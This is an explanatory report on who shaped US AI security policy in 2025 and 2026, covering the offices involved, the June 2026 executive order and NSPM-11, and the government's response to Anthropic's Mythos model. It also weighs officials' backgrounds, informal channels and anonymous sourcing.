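# Who within government shapes AI security policy: expertise, informal channels and accountability

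## The offices, people and legal powers behind US decisions on AI security

AI security means protection against serious harm from AI systems, such as a cyberattack, a biological weapon, a system acting outside its makers' control, or a hostile state obtaining advanced models or the chips that run them. No single US agency is responsible for all of this. Congress has not passed a law that broadly regulates AI, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026), a public-radio story from October. So the decisions fall to the president, his staff, and the heads of departments that already have relevant legal powers.

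Many of these people are non-specialist officials, whose training and careers are in finance, law and election campaigns rather than AI and computer security. Private calls and meetings also influence them. People who follow AI policy disagree about how much the officials' backgrounds and these private conversations matter, and the arguments depend on what each office has the power to do.

### Three examples of an AI security decision

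One example is testing a model before its release. American developers agree to give government staff early access to a frontier model (one of the most capable models at the time), and the staff measure, say, how well it breaks into computer networks. The main civilian tester has been the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small Commerce Department centre that took the name CAISSI in autumn 2026. *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* (June 2026) explains that the centre works through voluntary agreements with the leading developers. Horizon, which wrote the guide, runs fellowships that place technical people in federal offices.

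On exports, by contrast, the government can compel companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security, another part of Commerce, controls exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. It keeps the entity list, a blacklist of foreign organisations to which suppliers may not ship controlled goods without a licence. Commerce can also send a company an "is-informed" letter, telling it that a named item now needs a licence. In AI, the items that mattered used to be chips and the machines that make them. Then in June 2026, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter imposing export controls on Anthropic, a leading American AI company, which led to the takedown of its Fable and Mythos models.

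Departments other than Commerce can lobby for an export restriction but cannot issue one. Officials at Treasury, State, the Pentagon and the trade representative's office had wanted for months to blacklist Megaspeed, a Singapore firm that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained on CNBC that "Commerce has the pen," as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Lutnick Backs Out Of Nvidia Hearing, Then Backs In* (2026). Commerce acted against the firm on 23 November.

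Choosing a military supplier is also a security decision, since a supplier's terms can limit what the armed forces do with a model. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Turns to Ex-Uber Executive in Anthropic Feud Over AI* (2026) reported that in early 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, was negotiating with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, over how the department could use the company's models. The government's basic power in such a dispute is that of a customer, who can decline to buy or end the contract.

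### How a White House policy decision should run

A president who wants several agencies to act together usually signs an executive order or a presidential memorandum. Both are written instructions to the executive branch, and neither can give him powers he does not already have under the Constitution or a statute.

The formal process is the set of steps that a law, an order or a written staff procedure requires before a decision. Under an order that John F. Kennedy signed in 1962 and his successors have amended, a draft executive order goes to the White House budget office, then to the attorney general, whose lawyers check its form and legality, and then to the president. Each administration adds its own system of comments and meetings to these steps. On national security questions, the National Security Council usually meets first in working groups, then at the level of deputy department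 heads, then at the level of department heads (the "principals"), and finally with the president, who chairs the council.

The best on-the-record account of this process from the inside is Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, an interview with Dean Ball, who worked at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in 2025 and drafted most of the administration's AI strategy. Ball says one office "holds the pen", meaning it keeps the master copy, and sends the draft to every agency that would have to carry it out. The agencies send back comments, some of them contradictory, and the office holding the pen decides which to accept. Drafting therefore gives an office power even if it has little budget. Lawyers review the text before it reaches the president.

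Ball also says that the procedure leaves much open. The title of "assistant to the president" carries weight because few people have it, but below that rank he found that nobody cared about titles. Influence depended on who was in the room and who knew that a draft existed. Agencies sometimes sent him recommendations with no background and gave him two hours to approve them. He estimated that the chief of staff planned about ten days ahead, so an adviser who can say something useful immediately has a large advantage over one who needs a month. Responsibilities can also move abruptly. In late May 2025 Marco Rubio, who was both secretary of state and national security adviser, reorganised the National Security Council, and anything vaguely related to AI passed by default to Ball, who worked in an office of perhaps 25 or 30 people.

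Ball is a good witness because he took part in the process and spoke on the record. But he enjoyed the job and shares the administration's outlook. He also left before the Mythos model made AI a daily concern for cabinet secretaries, so his account of a congenial process without turf wars may not describe 2026.

An informal channel is any route of influence that the formal process does not prescribe, such as a private call to the president. One seems to have influenced the main AI security order of 2026. Trump rejected a broader draft on 21 May, hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a note to clients from the lobbying firm BGR.

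### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Trump signed the narrower version on 2 June as Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It deals almost entirely with cyberattacks. That reflects the spring's events, when Mythos had shown that it could carry them out. The main assignments are these:

- The Treasury secretary had 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, who join voluntarily. Its job is to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm the ones that turn up, and set priorities for patching. Treasury consults the national cyber director, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).
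- Treasury, the Pentagon (acting through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through CISA) had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
- The NSA director makes that determination, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.
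- The same three departments design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose the trusted partners who get it early.
- CISA issues binding directives to speed up the cyber defence of civilian agencies, and the attorney general gives priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

The government gets access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to other trusted partners, which may be well before the public release. Developers can decline to take part. Under its final clause, section 3 does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The clause doesn't limit officials' powers under other laws, so Lutnick could still impose export controls on Anthropic later the same month. Axios described the effect of the controls as a licensing regime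 that might in time reach other companies.

The text does not mention CAISI. The three lead departments must consult the commerce secretary "through" the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the standards agency that houses CAISI. CAISI already had testing agreements with the developers, but it has at most an advisory role, through a commerce secretary two levels above it, while an intelligence agency, the NSA, has the leading role. There is a clear case for choosing the NSA, because it has one of the government's largest pools of cyber talent and a classified benchmark needs people with clearances. Horizon notes, though, that the arrangement surprised some observers, and that OpenAI and others wanted a civilian agency to do the evaluations.

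The departments also consult the chief of staff indirectly, "through the National Cyber Director", so on paper Susie Wiles, who then held the post, gave her input through an official junior to her.

### Memorandum NSPM-11

Three days later, on 5 June, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which governs how the armed forces and intelligence agencies buy, use and protect AI. It defines "AI security" more narrowly, as keeping AI systems confidential, intact and available. By that definition, a model that helps someone build a pathogen is not a security failure if nobody has tampered with it.

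Under the memorandum, agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable, degrade or secretly alter an AI system on which the military depends. The heads of the agencies concerned must also, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that "have repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policies. The agency heads may grant waivers of up to a year, but must report each one in writing within 30 days to the science adviser and the national security adviser.

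Much of the rest sets deadlines. The Pentagon had 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons. The NSA's AI Security Center, working with the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the director of national intelligence, had 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies against threats such as distillation, in which a rival trains a copy of a model on the original's answers. The Pentagon, through the NSA, and the director of national intelligence also had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security settings. This was the second provision to give the NSA a role in model evaluation without mentioning CAISI.

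### Influential offices without a task

The memorandum went to fifteen officials, but not to the vice president, the commerce secretary or the chief of staff. Horizon's guide lists the chief of staff as named in both documents, but only the order names the office. Neither document gives the Bureau of Industry and Security an assignment, yet within weeks the argument centred on its export powers.

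Vice President JD Vance has no task either, but Horizon reports that in April he and Bessent questioned the heads of the big AI and technology companies about model security in the run-up to Mythos's release. The National Economic Council is missing too, although Axios described one of its staff, Ryan Baasch, as the person carrying on Sacks's work inside the White House. By then Sacks had moved to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, an outside panel with no role in either document. The order did provide for consulting Wiles, but Horizon, relying on press reports, calls her a central figure who pushed for the voluntary approach, a much larger role than the text suggests.

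None of this is improper in itself, since a president can take advice from anyone. But someone who read only the two documents would be badly wrong about who has influence.

### The office-holders

The table covers the eleven people mentioned most often in accounts of AI security decisions between January 2025 and early December 2026. Four of them (Sacks, Krishnan, Kratsios and Michael) came from the business side of technology, which does not imply technical training. The other seven fit the description of a non-specialist official.

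| Name | Professional background | Offices and dates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| David Sacks | Silicon Valley investor | White House AI and crypto "czar" from January 2025 to early 2026; then co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology |
| Sriram Krishnan | Technology investor and product manager | Senior White House AI adviser from early 2025 to June 2026 |
| Michael Kratsios | Technology investment and management; US chief technology officer in Trump's first term | President's science adviser; director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy since March 2025 |
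| Sean Cairncross | Lawyer; Republican Party official; head of a foreign aid agency | National cyber director, August 2025 to November 2026 |
| Scott Bessent | Hedge fund manager | Treasury secretary since January 2025 |
| Howard Lutnick | Head of the finance firm Cantor Fitzgerald | Commerce secretary since February 2025 |
| Susie Wiles | Political strategist; ran Trump's 2024 campaign | White House chief of staff, January 2025 to November 2026 |
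| Stephen Miller | Speechwriter and political aide | Deputy chief of staff for policy and homeland security adviser from January 2025; chief of staff since 9 November 2026 |
| Pete Hegseth | Army National Guard officer; television presenter | Defense secretary (now "secretary of war") since January 2025 |
| Emil Michael | Law graduate; chief business officer of Uber | Under secretary for research and engineering at the Pentagon since May 2025 |
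| Jay Clayton | Lawyer; former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission | US attorney in Manhattan until 2026; director of national intelligence since August 2026; AI czar since October 2026; acting national cyber director since November 2026 |

Two of these offices changed hands in November 2026, just after Republicans lost both houses of Congress in the midterm elections. On Friday 6 November, Trump named Miller to replace Wiles as chief of staff from the following Monday, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Trump names Stephen Miller chief of staff, replacing Susie Wiles* (2026). The chief of staff matters for AI because he manages the president's staff and drives his agenda. Miller was known mainly for his work on immigration and had played little visible part in AI policy, although he received NSPM-11 as homeland security adviser.

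On 19 November, news broke that Trump was replacing Cairncross at the Office of the National Cyber Director with Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, who had held senior technology and security jobs at companies including Unilever and Siemens. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Kirsten Davies Tapped as Acting White House Cyber Director* reported that she would start as acting director. By 23 November the plan had changed. Isenstadt and Curi's *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy* (2026) reported that Trump would nominate Davies for the permanent job, and that Clayton would act as director, with her advice, until the Senate confirmed her. Clayton already led the Super Intelligence Force, the White House AI group that Trump had announced in October. So by early December Clayton, a lawyer, was running national intelligence, AI coordination and cyber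 policy, with a specialist advising him.

### How far to trust unnamed officials

Almost everything publicly known about private influence on these decisions comes from anonymous sources who spoke to reporters. Their accounts of Cairncross's departure differ. The Daily Beast's *Top Trump Official Abruptly Ditches White House* reports that two sources told Axios he did not want to serve another two years and hoped to leave the Senate time to confirm a successor before Democrats took over. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* reports that one person told the Wall Street Journal that Trump supported firing him because he lacked the credentials for the job, and that replacing him was among Miller's first tasks.

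The first story lets Cairncross leave with dignity, and the second makes the new chief of staff look decisive. Both could be partly true. They agree that he left and that Trump chose Davies to succeed him, and this is the part anyone can check. Davies publicly thanked Trump and Miller for their faith in her, which fits Miller having had a hand in her appointment but does not explain why Cairncross left.

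Unnamed officials tend to be reliable on whether a meeting took place and who attended, because others who were there can easily refute a false report. They are much less reliable on motives and on whose argument won, because they are often parties to the dispute. In June, for example, Axios reported a clash between Bessent and Cairncross. Its sources said Cairncross thought Treasury was too involved, while Bessent's side thought Cairncross was too slow. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, said on the record that the two were working closely together, but a spokeswoman would say that whether or not it was true. Five months later the Journal reported that Cairncross had at times clashed with others in the administration over how to oversee AI models. Together, the reports make some friction quite likely, but they don't show who was right.

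Repetition can also mislead. BGR and Horizon both say Sacks intervened against the May draft of the order, but both cite press reports, so they may well be repeating the same original story. When "a White House official" explains an appointment to several outlets on the same day, the official is probably giving the authorised version anonymously. Such an account is good evidence of what the White House wants people to believe, and usually of the appointment itself.

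The most serious anonymous claims of the period are still unresolved. On 3 December CBS News cited four people familiar with Commerce's enforcement arm who alleged that Lutnick and other senior officials had impeded dozens of investigations into suspected transfers of Nvidia chips to China. Lutnick's spokesperson called the claims that he interfered "completely false", according to RadarOnline's *Howard Lutnick Fires Back at 'Nasty' Media Reports* (2026). Having four sources makes the allegation more credible, and Bessent's on-camera complaint about delay over Megaspeed is consistent with it. However, Bessent runs a rival department, and his complaint was about delay rather than interference. Lutnick has agreed to answer questions in public before the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce (2026).

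## How officials without technical training gain influence

Before the spring of 2026, few people would have named the Treasury secretary among those who matter to AI security. Horizon observed in June that his department had had very little to do with AI policy six months earlier. It can look odd for a former hedge fund manager to become a leading voice on a technical subject, but the routes to that position are fairly ordinary, and there are at least five of them:

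- A threat falls on a sector that the official already looks after.
- The official controls what reaches the president.
- The official holds a legal power that fits the problem.
- A leader who trusts someone gives that person the job.
- A demonstration makes a leader care about the subject, and the people close to him gain from it.

Most of these routes were in use in April 2026, when the US government was working out what to do about Mythos.

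### The April 2026 response to Mythos

Anthropic and the administration were already in a bitter dispute. Axios' *Anthropic's peace talks* (2026) reports that in late February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's Dario Amodei until the end of the week to accept the Pentagon's terms. Amodei refused to let the military use his models without restrictions. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply chain risk, and Trump told every agency to stop using its products. Yet officials already knew about Mythos in February, according to The Daily Beast's *Secret White House Rift Leaks After Trump's Sudden U-Turn*, which summarises a Politico report.

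The earliest reported high-level contact was a call on which Vance and Bessent questioned the heads of the big AI companies. It took place a week before the release, according to Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026), which relays a CNBC story. The call included Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Alphabet, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, and the heads of the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike.

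*How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* (Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews, 2026) describes what may be a different call. It reports that a White House briefing had helped to alarm Vance, who told the executives that the new models could disrupt small-town banks, hospitals and water plants, and that local governments could not defend these services. Elon Musk was on this call, as were Bessent, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross from the government, but the account does not mention the two security firms. The dates differ too. Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April, so a call one week earlier would have taken place around the end of March. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* places Vance's call in the week when Bloomberg reported that outsiders had got into Mythos through a vendor, which must have been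 after the announcement. There were probably two calls, though it is possible that there was only one and its date was misreported.

On 7 April, Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs to the Treasury. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan could not attend. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) reports that the meeting was meant to ensure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions. Some of its sources thought Powell's presence showed that the worry was about the financial system and was unrelated to the feud with Anthropic.

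Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on television, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). Many of the bankers were in Washington anyway for a lobby group's event, and Bessent later told Fox News that the meeting with Powell and the bankers was "less dramatic" than it had seemed.

Hassett also said that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out." But Anthropic says it limited the model to selected customers because of what the model could do. Both the administration and the company had reason to claim credit for the decision. *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, a legal commentary in Notice & Comment, also treats the decision as Anthropic's own, made after internal tests.

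By the middle of the month, some intelligence agencies and the cyber agency CISA were testing the model, and Treasury was asking for access. Anthropic had hired consultants with ties to Trump's circle. The job of sorting this out went to Susie Wiles, the chief of staff. A Trump adviser told Axios that everyone was complaining, "so this got elevated to Susie to hear Dario out" (*Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw*, 2026).

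Amodei went to the West Wing on Friday 17 April for a meeting that Bessent and Cairncross also joined, according to Politico's *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross is leading the effort*, published in May. Both sides had already tried to separate the Pentagon quarrel from Anthropic's dealings with the rest of the government, so the practical subject was how other departments could use Mythos. One official unfriendly to the company complained that it was using the model "to find friendly ears in the government" and was succeeding. The White House later described the meeting as introductory and productive. When reporters asked Trump about it, he said, "I have no idea," according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Meeting Was Productive, White House Says* (2026). He may have been avoiding the question. If he meant it, his chief of staff had reopened relations with a company he had publicly banned,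 and he was not following closely.

It probably helped that David Sacks, one of Anthropic's loudest critics, had publicly said the threat was real. *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (Boak and O'Brien, 2026) quotes him telling his podcast listeners to "take this seriously" because better coding models are bound to be better at finding and exploiting software flaws.

By 29 April the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies bypass the Pentagon's designation and adopt Mythos, according to Axios' *White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic* (2026). The White House also asked Anthropic not to give the model to more companies for now, and put Cairncross in charge of the government's response.

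### Responsibility for a threatened sector

Bessent's involvement in AI policy began with the banks. When a new technology endangers an industry, its leaders take their worries to the department they already deal with. The head of that department can call them all in, and so learns things that his colleagues don't know. He then argues at the White House that the problem is his responsibility, and the staff there find it natural to give him a role in shaping the next policy.

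Banks had been working with Treasury and the Federal Reserve for years on ways to move money if the main payment systems failed. In early 2026 they warned that advanced models could expose those systems to attack, and this drew Bessent in, according to *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* (Mueller, 2026). The most important system is Fedwire, which the Federal Reserve runs and banks use to send each other money instantly. It carried more than 54 million transfers worth over $283 trillion in the first quarter of 2026. The private alternatives could not absorb that volume.

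A Treasury secretary with four decades in markets doesn't need to know how a language model works to understand what a day without Fedwire would do, and he understands it better than a machine-learning researcher would. But he needs help to judge how likely Mythos, or a successor, is to cause such an outage.

The executive order of 2 June gave Treasury the cybersecurity clearinghouse and a share in designing the test for powerful models. By then Bessent also had a reputation as the person to contact. *How the world's top AI models were revived* (Axios, 2026) reported that he was the first official to hear when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the administration about a problem Amazon had found with the safeguards on Anthropic's models. But Wired's July guide to the officials competing over AI policy said Bessent had played virtually no role in restricting Anthropic, which Commerce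 did using its export power.

### Control over what reaches the president

A department that wants a presidential order needs the president's time and signature. The chief of staff decides which proposals reach the president, in what form, and who is in the room when they are discussed. Department heads therefore bargain beforehand with the chief of staff, who can change a proposal or drop it without taking a public position on it.

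Wiles, a campaign strategist, sorted AI proposals for most of 2026. Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Cairncross all took their departments' positions directly to her, and she examined proposals from every side before they reached the Oval Office, according to Wired. A senior White House official told the magazine that the argument had ten sides, not two. With so many sides disagreeing and little formal coordination, the person who sorts the proposals has a lot of power.

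After Trump dropped the May draft of the executive order, Wiles led the officials trying to revive it, according to *The Trump Administration Is At War With Itself Over AI Regulation* (2026). She and Bessent got him to sign a slimmer version. By September they and others had been meeting almost daily for months to discuss AI risks and possible guardrails, according to *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times.

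Wired's claim that Wiles's decision "invariably ends up being final" is too strong. Sacks's last-minute call to Trump in May surprised her, and over the summer several technology executives talked the president out of another plan that some of her colleagues favoured. She controlled papers and meetings, but Trump answers his own phone, so people could reach him without going through her.

### Holding a legal power

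Lutnick's case is different because his influence came from a power Commerce already had. When a problem arises that no existing procedure covers, the president wants to act quickly and new legislation would take too long, so his staff look for a power already in law. The official who holds that power signs the document, and the affected companies then have to deal with that official.

In early 2026 Lutnick seemed to be losing influence. Sources told Axios that he strayed from the administration's message in television interviews and did not fully understand what his department covered. Then on 12 June, at Trump's direction, he phoned Amodei to say that a letter imposing export controls was on its way. Within days a senior official was praising him for "fixing a problem" instead of being one, and he was leading meetings on the sidelines of the G7 summit about access to advanced models.

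His fortunes improved between spring and June because Trump now wanted the export power used; the law itself had not changed. Together with the Megaspeed affair, in which Commerce held off for months, this suggests that an official with a legal power can delay a good deal alone but needs the president's support for anything dramatic. Having such a power also brings rivals. Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026) reports that by September Commerce and the White House technology office were at odds behind the scenes of a G20 meeting in North Carolina.

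### Trust first, then an office

Some officials first work for a politician in a campaign or an earlier administration, and take on a policy area only after the politician comes to see them as loyal and capable. The politician gives them an office, sometimes one with little legal power of its own. When other people see that the office-holder can get a decision, they start bringing issues to the office.

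Cairncross was chief operating officer of the Republican National Committee in 2016 and again in 2024. In between, he advised Trump's first chief of staff and ran a foreign aid agency. The Record's *Trump's national cyber director nominee grilled about his resume, proposed spending cuts* reports that senators at his confirmation hearing in June 2025 asked how someone with no cyber experience could take over a post that experts had held. He conceded that he had no technical background and pointed to what he had learned from the "user side", at organisations that hackers had attacked. In his *Opening Statement* (2025), he thanked Trump for "trusting me to lead this important mission." Chris Inglis, the first national cyber director and a veteran of the intelligence agencies, endorsed him, and the Senate confirmed him by a wide margin.

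The design of the office makes the president's trust unusually important. Congress created the post of national cyber director in 2021 to coordinate cyber policy across the government. *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* (Frazier, 2026) draws on an earlier analysis by John Costello and Mark Montgomery, who found that the law gave the director duties but few independent powers. In their view, a director's effectiveness depends on being close to the president and having his confidence.

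Inglis and his successor, Harry Coker, had spent decades on digital security in the intelligence agencies, but both struggled at times to influence the Biden White House, which relied on the cyber staff of its National Security Council. Cairncross knew far less about the subject but gained more influence. Politico's sources say he received the Mythos assignment because Trump and Wiles trusted him and considered him a skilled operator. Top-priority matters went through his office, one former official said, "because Susie Wiles trusts Sean so much."

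An official can lose this kind of trust when the person who gives it leaves. News that Cairncross was leaving came ten days after Wiles left. The timing is what one would expect if his standing had depended on hers, but it doesn't prove that it did.

Jay Clayton, a lawyer, rose in a similar way. Trump had picked him for three other posts, the first in 2017, before giving him any work on AI. Trump presumably trusts him, though there is much less testimony about Clayton than about Cairncross. Leading the intelligence agencies also gave Clayton a reason to work on AI that didn't depend on that trust.

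### A demonstration that moves the leader

The best-known demonstration of AI to a president was given to Joe Biden. In such a demonstration, someone with access to a leader picks an example the leader cares about, shows the system working on it, and lets the leader draw his own conclusions. The leader then tells the people in the room that the subject matters, and one of them organises the follow-up.

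In March 2023, Biden's science adviser, Arati Prabhakar, showed him ChatGPT on a laptop in the Oval Office, according to Levy (2024), in *The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar*. Diamond's *From ChatGPT to executive orders* (CNN, June 2023) puts the session in early April. They asked ChatGPT about a Supreme Court case over rights to the Delaware River, which Biden had joked gave his home state a claim to Bruce Springsteen. It produced an explanation for a first-grader, text that looked like a formal legal brief, and a song in Springsteen's style. Biden also saw an AI-generated image of his dog behind the Oval Office desk, Quartz reported.

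The meeting went on to cybersecurity and jobs, and Biden ended it by reminding his aides that AI should be a top priority. Jeff Zients, the chief of staff, was among them, and his office was already steering meetings of senior officials on AI two or three times a week. Biden signed a broad executive order on AI that October.

The laptop demonstration more likely gave presidential backing to work already under way than started it. TIME's profile, *Arati Prabhakar*, suggests that the order might not have happened without her. But Diamond's account, written months before the order, reports that AI had been a clear priority inside the West Wing for weeks, and that officials credited the speed-up partly to Zients, who had arrived in February. ChatGPT's public success had also already alarmed Congress.

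Prabhakar has a doctorate in applied physics and had run both the national standards agency and the Pentagon's research agency. Biden, whom she persuaded, and Zients, a businessman, had no technical training. Zients gained a large role in AI policy because Biden was interested in it.

A White House briefing alarmed Vance in 2026. He had warned in Paris in February 2025 that overregulation could kill the AI industry, but by April 2026 he was telling the industry that its models threatened water plants. Trump has been harder to persuade. In September his aides were having little luck convincing him that AI has significant downsides, according to Hindustan Times, and a senior official said he was "interested" in it but "doesn't use it all the time."

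### The dispute between Bessent and Cairncross

By May two officials had a good claim to lead the government's work on Mythos, Bessent because he dealt with the banks and Cairncross because he had been assigned the job. They fell out over where each one's responsibilities ended and how fast to move.

Bessent complained that Cairncross was too slow to address the risks to critical infrastructure and the financial system, four people told Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026) for *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy*. Dimon had already told Bessent he was worried about the pace of the government's response, according to Politico, so the complaint had some support outside Treasury. More than 30 House members from both parties also wrote to Cairncross urging action.

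Cairncross's objection that Treasury was too involved had merit on paper, since his office was meant to coordinate cyber policy across departments, including Treasury.

Nine other officials and company representatives told Politico that Cairncross lacked urgency, expertise or both. They said he would open meetings with executives and then hand them over to his chief of staff, Lara Smith, who had no technical background either. Three officials also said his office had tried to rush the executive order through before several agencies were happy with the wording. Other agencies found parts of the draft impractical on legal or privacy grounds, and resisted it so strongly that its drafters effectively had to start again.

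Cairncross has been accused of both dawdling and rushing, and both could be true if his office lacked the people to do the slow part properly. The Biden administration had staffed the office with nearly 100 people, while Cairncross had about three dozen, only a few of whom worked on policy. Trump's budget included 85 full-time posts, according to Frazier, so many were probably vacant. Trump had also cut the cyber staff of the National Security Council, who might otherwise have helped. Some of the blame therefore belongs to decisions made above Cairncross, though his critics say he chose to keep his team small.

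Current and former staff defended him to Wired, saying that he took the hard security problems seriously and let specialists get on with their work, whereas a software engineer in his place might have interfered in everything. A manager who doesn't understand the details is sometimes easier to work for. But that is little help when his head of policy is leaving, as happened in June.

The two men largely agreed on policy but fought over who would run the response and how fast. Both belonged to the group that tried to revive the executive order. According to the September account, they and Wiles often pushed for more government scrutiny, over the opposition of Sacks and several technology executives.

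### Learning about AI from the companies

Some White House aides had to learn about AI on the job, and did so partly by asking people in the industry how things worked, Hindustan Times reported. The calls in March and April were early examples, and regular calls with Altman and with Anthropic's executives followed.

Before some of the spring meetings, Cairncross's office sent companies a list of questions that included "What is the most effective role for the government?" Some recipients took that question as a sign that the office understood neither AI nor federal cyber policy. It could also be an ordinary consultation question, and it would have drawn less scorn from an office with a stronger reputation.

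The lessons became more technical in June, when Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to work on its models' safeguards with government specialists. Tom Brown, one of the company's founders, went through the models' behaviour with the specialists line by line. Officials had begun to study biological weapons as well as cyberattacks, and senior people from the health department joined some of the meetings.

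It was reasonable for officials to ask developers how their systems work, and nobody else knew Mythos as well as Anthropic did. But the companies explaining the technology had their own interests. Anthropic wanted its court fight settled and its models in government use, and other companies wanted to avoid rules that might favour Anthropic. Officials complained that the executives gave them mixed messages. Vance said in September that so many AI companies "begging the government to regulate them" looked to him a bit like a Trojan horse.

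Officials can check a company's claims against tests by government staff. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, had evaluated Mythos by 17 April and called it a "step up" over earlier models that were already improving quickly. In Washington, the NSA and the CIA took part in some of the evaluations. It is much easier to establish who telephoned whom than how much of this evidence reached the officials making the decisions, and in what form.

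### Do officials' positions follow their offices?

Political scientists explain disputes like these with a theory called bureaucratic politics. In *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis, Graham Allison argued that government decisions often result from bargaining among officials who see different parts of a problem and want different things, rather than from the considered choice of a single mind. He used a Washington saying, "where you stand depends on where you sit." In its simple form, the theory predicts an official's position on an issue from the office they hold, but Allison thought this prediction was most reliable on matters such as budgets and procurement.

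Stephen Krasner objected in *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972) that presidents choose the department heads and decide whose advice to hear, so their own values matter more than bureaucratic bargaining.

In May 2026, the press readily used the language of bureaucratic politics. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* described a "knife fight" between Commerce, the intelligence agencies and factions friendly to industry. The table compares what one would expect from each office with what its holder reportedly did.

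| Official | Expected from the office | Reported behaviour | Fit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bessent, Treasury | Protect banks and payment systems | Pressed for quick action on both | Good |
| Cairncross, cyber director | Claim the lead and press for urgency | Claimed the lead; colleagues found him slow | Partial |
| Hegseth, Pentagon | Obtain the best models for the military | Blacklisted Anthropic; thought the May order too weak | Poor on Anthropic, fair on the order |
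| Lutnick, Commerce | Promote American business and also restrict exports | Restricted Anthropic; played down a strong Chinese model | Either course would fit |
| Vance, vice president | Nothing in particular | Went from warning about regulation to warning about attacks | No prediction to test |
| Sacks, outside adviser | Nothing in particular | Kept the views he had held as czar | Office irrelevant |

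Allison's theory fits Bessent and the quarrel over territory well, but it fits the Pentagon in April poorly. A defence department might be expected to want the strongest hacking tool available, yet an official told Axios that "every agency except" the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic. The Pentagon was partly protecting its freedom to use what it buys however it likes, which is consistent with the theory. But some people there had also come to loathe Amodei during the negotiations, and their official roles don't explain that.

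The theory has a different weakness when applied to the Commerce Department. The department's mission includes both promoting sales of American technology abroad and blocking some of them, so the theory can explain almost anything Lutnick does, but only after he has done it.

The theory is also poor at predicting who will have influence. CISA exists to protect civilian networks and critical infrastructure, which Mythos threatened, yet it played a secondary role. One industry source described the agency as "at the table, not in the game" in Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). CISA had lost about a third of its staff in a year and had no confirmed director. Sacks, who had no department, stopped an executive order. Krasner's objection looks strong here, because the president decided who would have resources and whose calls he would take.

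### Events, offices or personalities

Events best explain when these officials gain influence. Bessent, Wiles, Lutnick and Vance had the same offices and personalities throughout 2025 and the first months of 2026, and none of them was a leading figure in AI security. Then Anthropic built a model that could break into computers. Bessent, Wiles and Vance became involved within weeks, and Lutnick within a couple of months. Much the same happened in the Biden White House when ChatGPT became popular.

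The offices that officials hold help explain which of them an event draws in. Treasury was at the centre while the danger was to networks and payments, and health department officials became involved when the discussion turned to biological weapons. Bloomberg reported that the Bank of Canada met the country's banks about Mythos in the same week as Bessent's meeting, and that the Bank of England was preparing to do the same. Bessent's personality and any wish to impress Trump cannot explain those meetings, so almost any Treasury secretary would probably have called in the bankers that April.

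It seems less certain that another Treasury secretary would have become "one of the point people on our AI policy," as Bessent described himself in June. He already had a strong position in the administration, and Semafor's *How Scott Bessent took over the global economy* quotes the investor Paul Tudor Jones calling him its "standout". Hospitals and water plants were also in danger, yet accounts of April barely mention the heads of the departments responsible for them. Personality and personal ties also seem to explain Cairncross's assignment, the length of the Pentagon's feud with Anthropic, and the outcome of individual decisions such as the cancelled signing in May.

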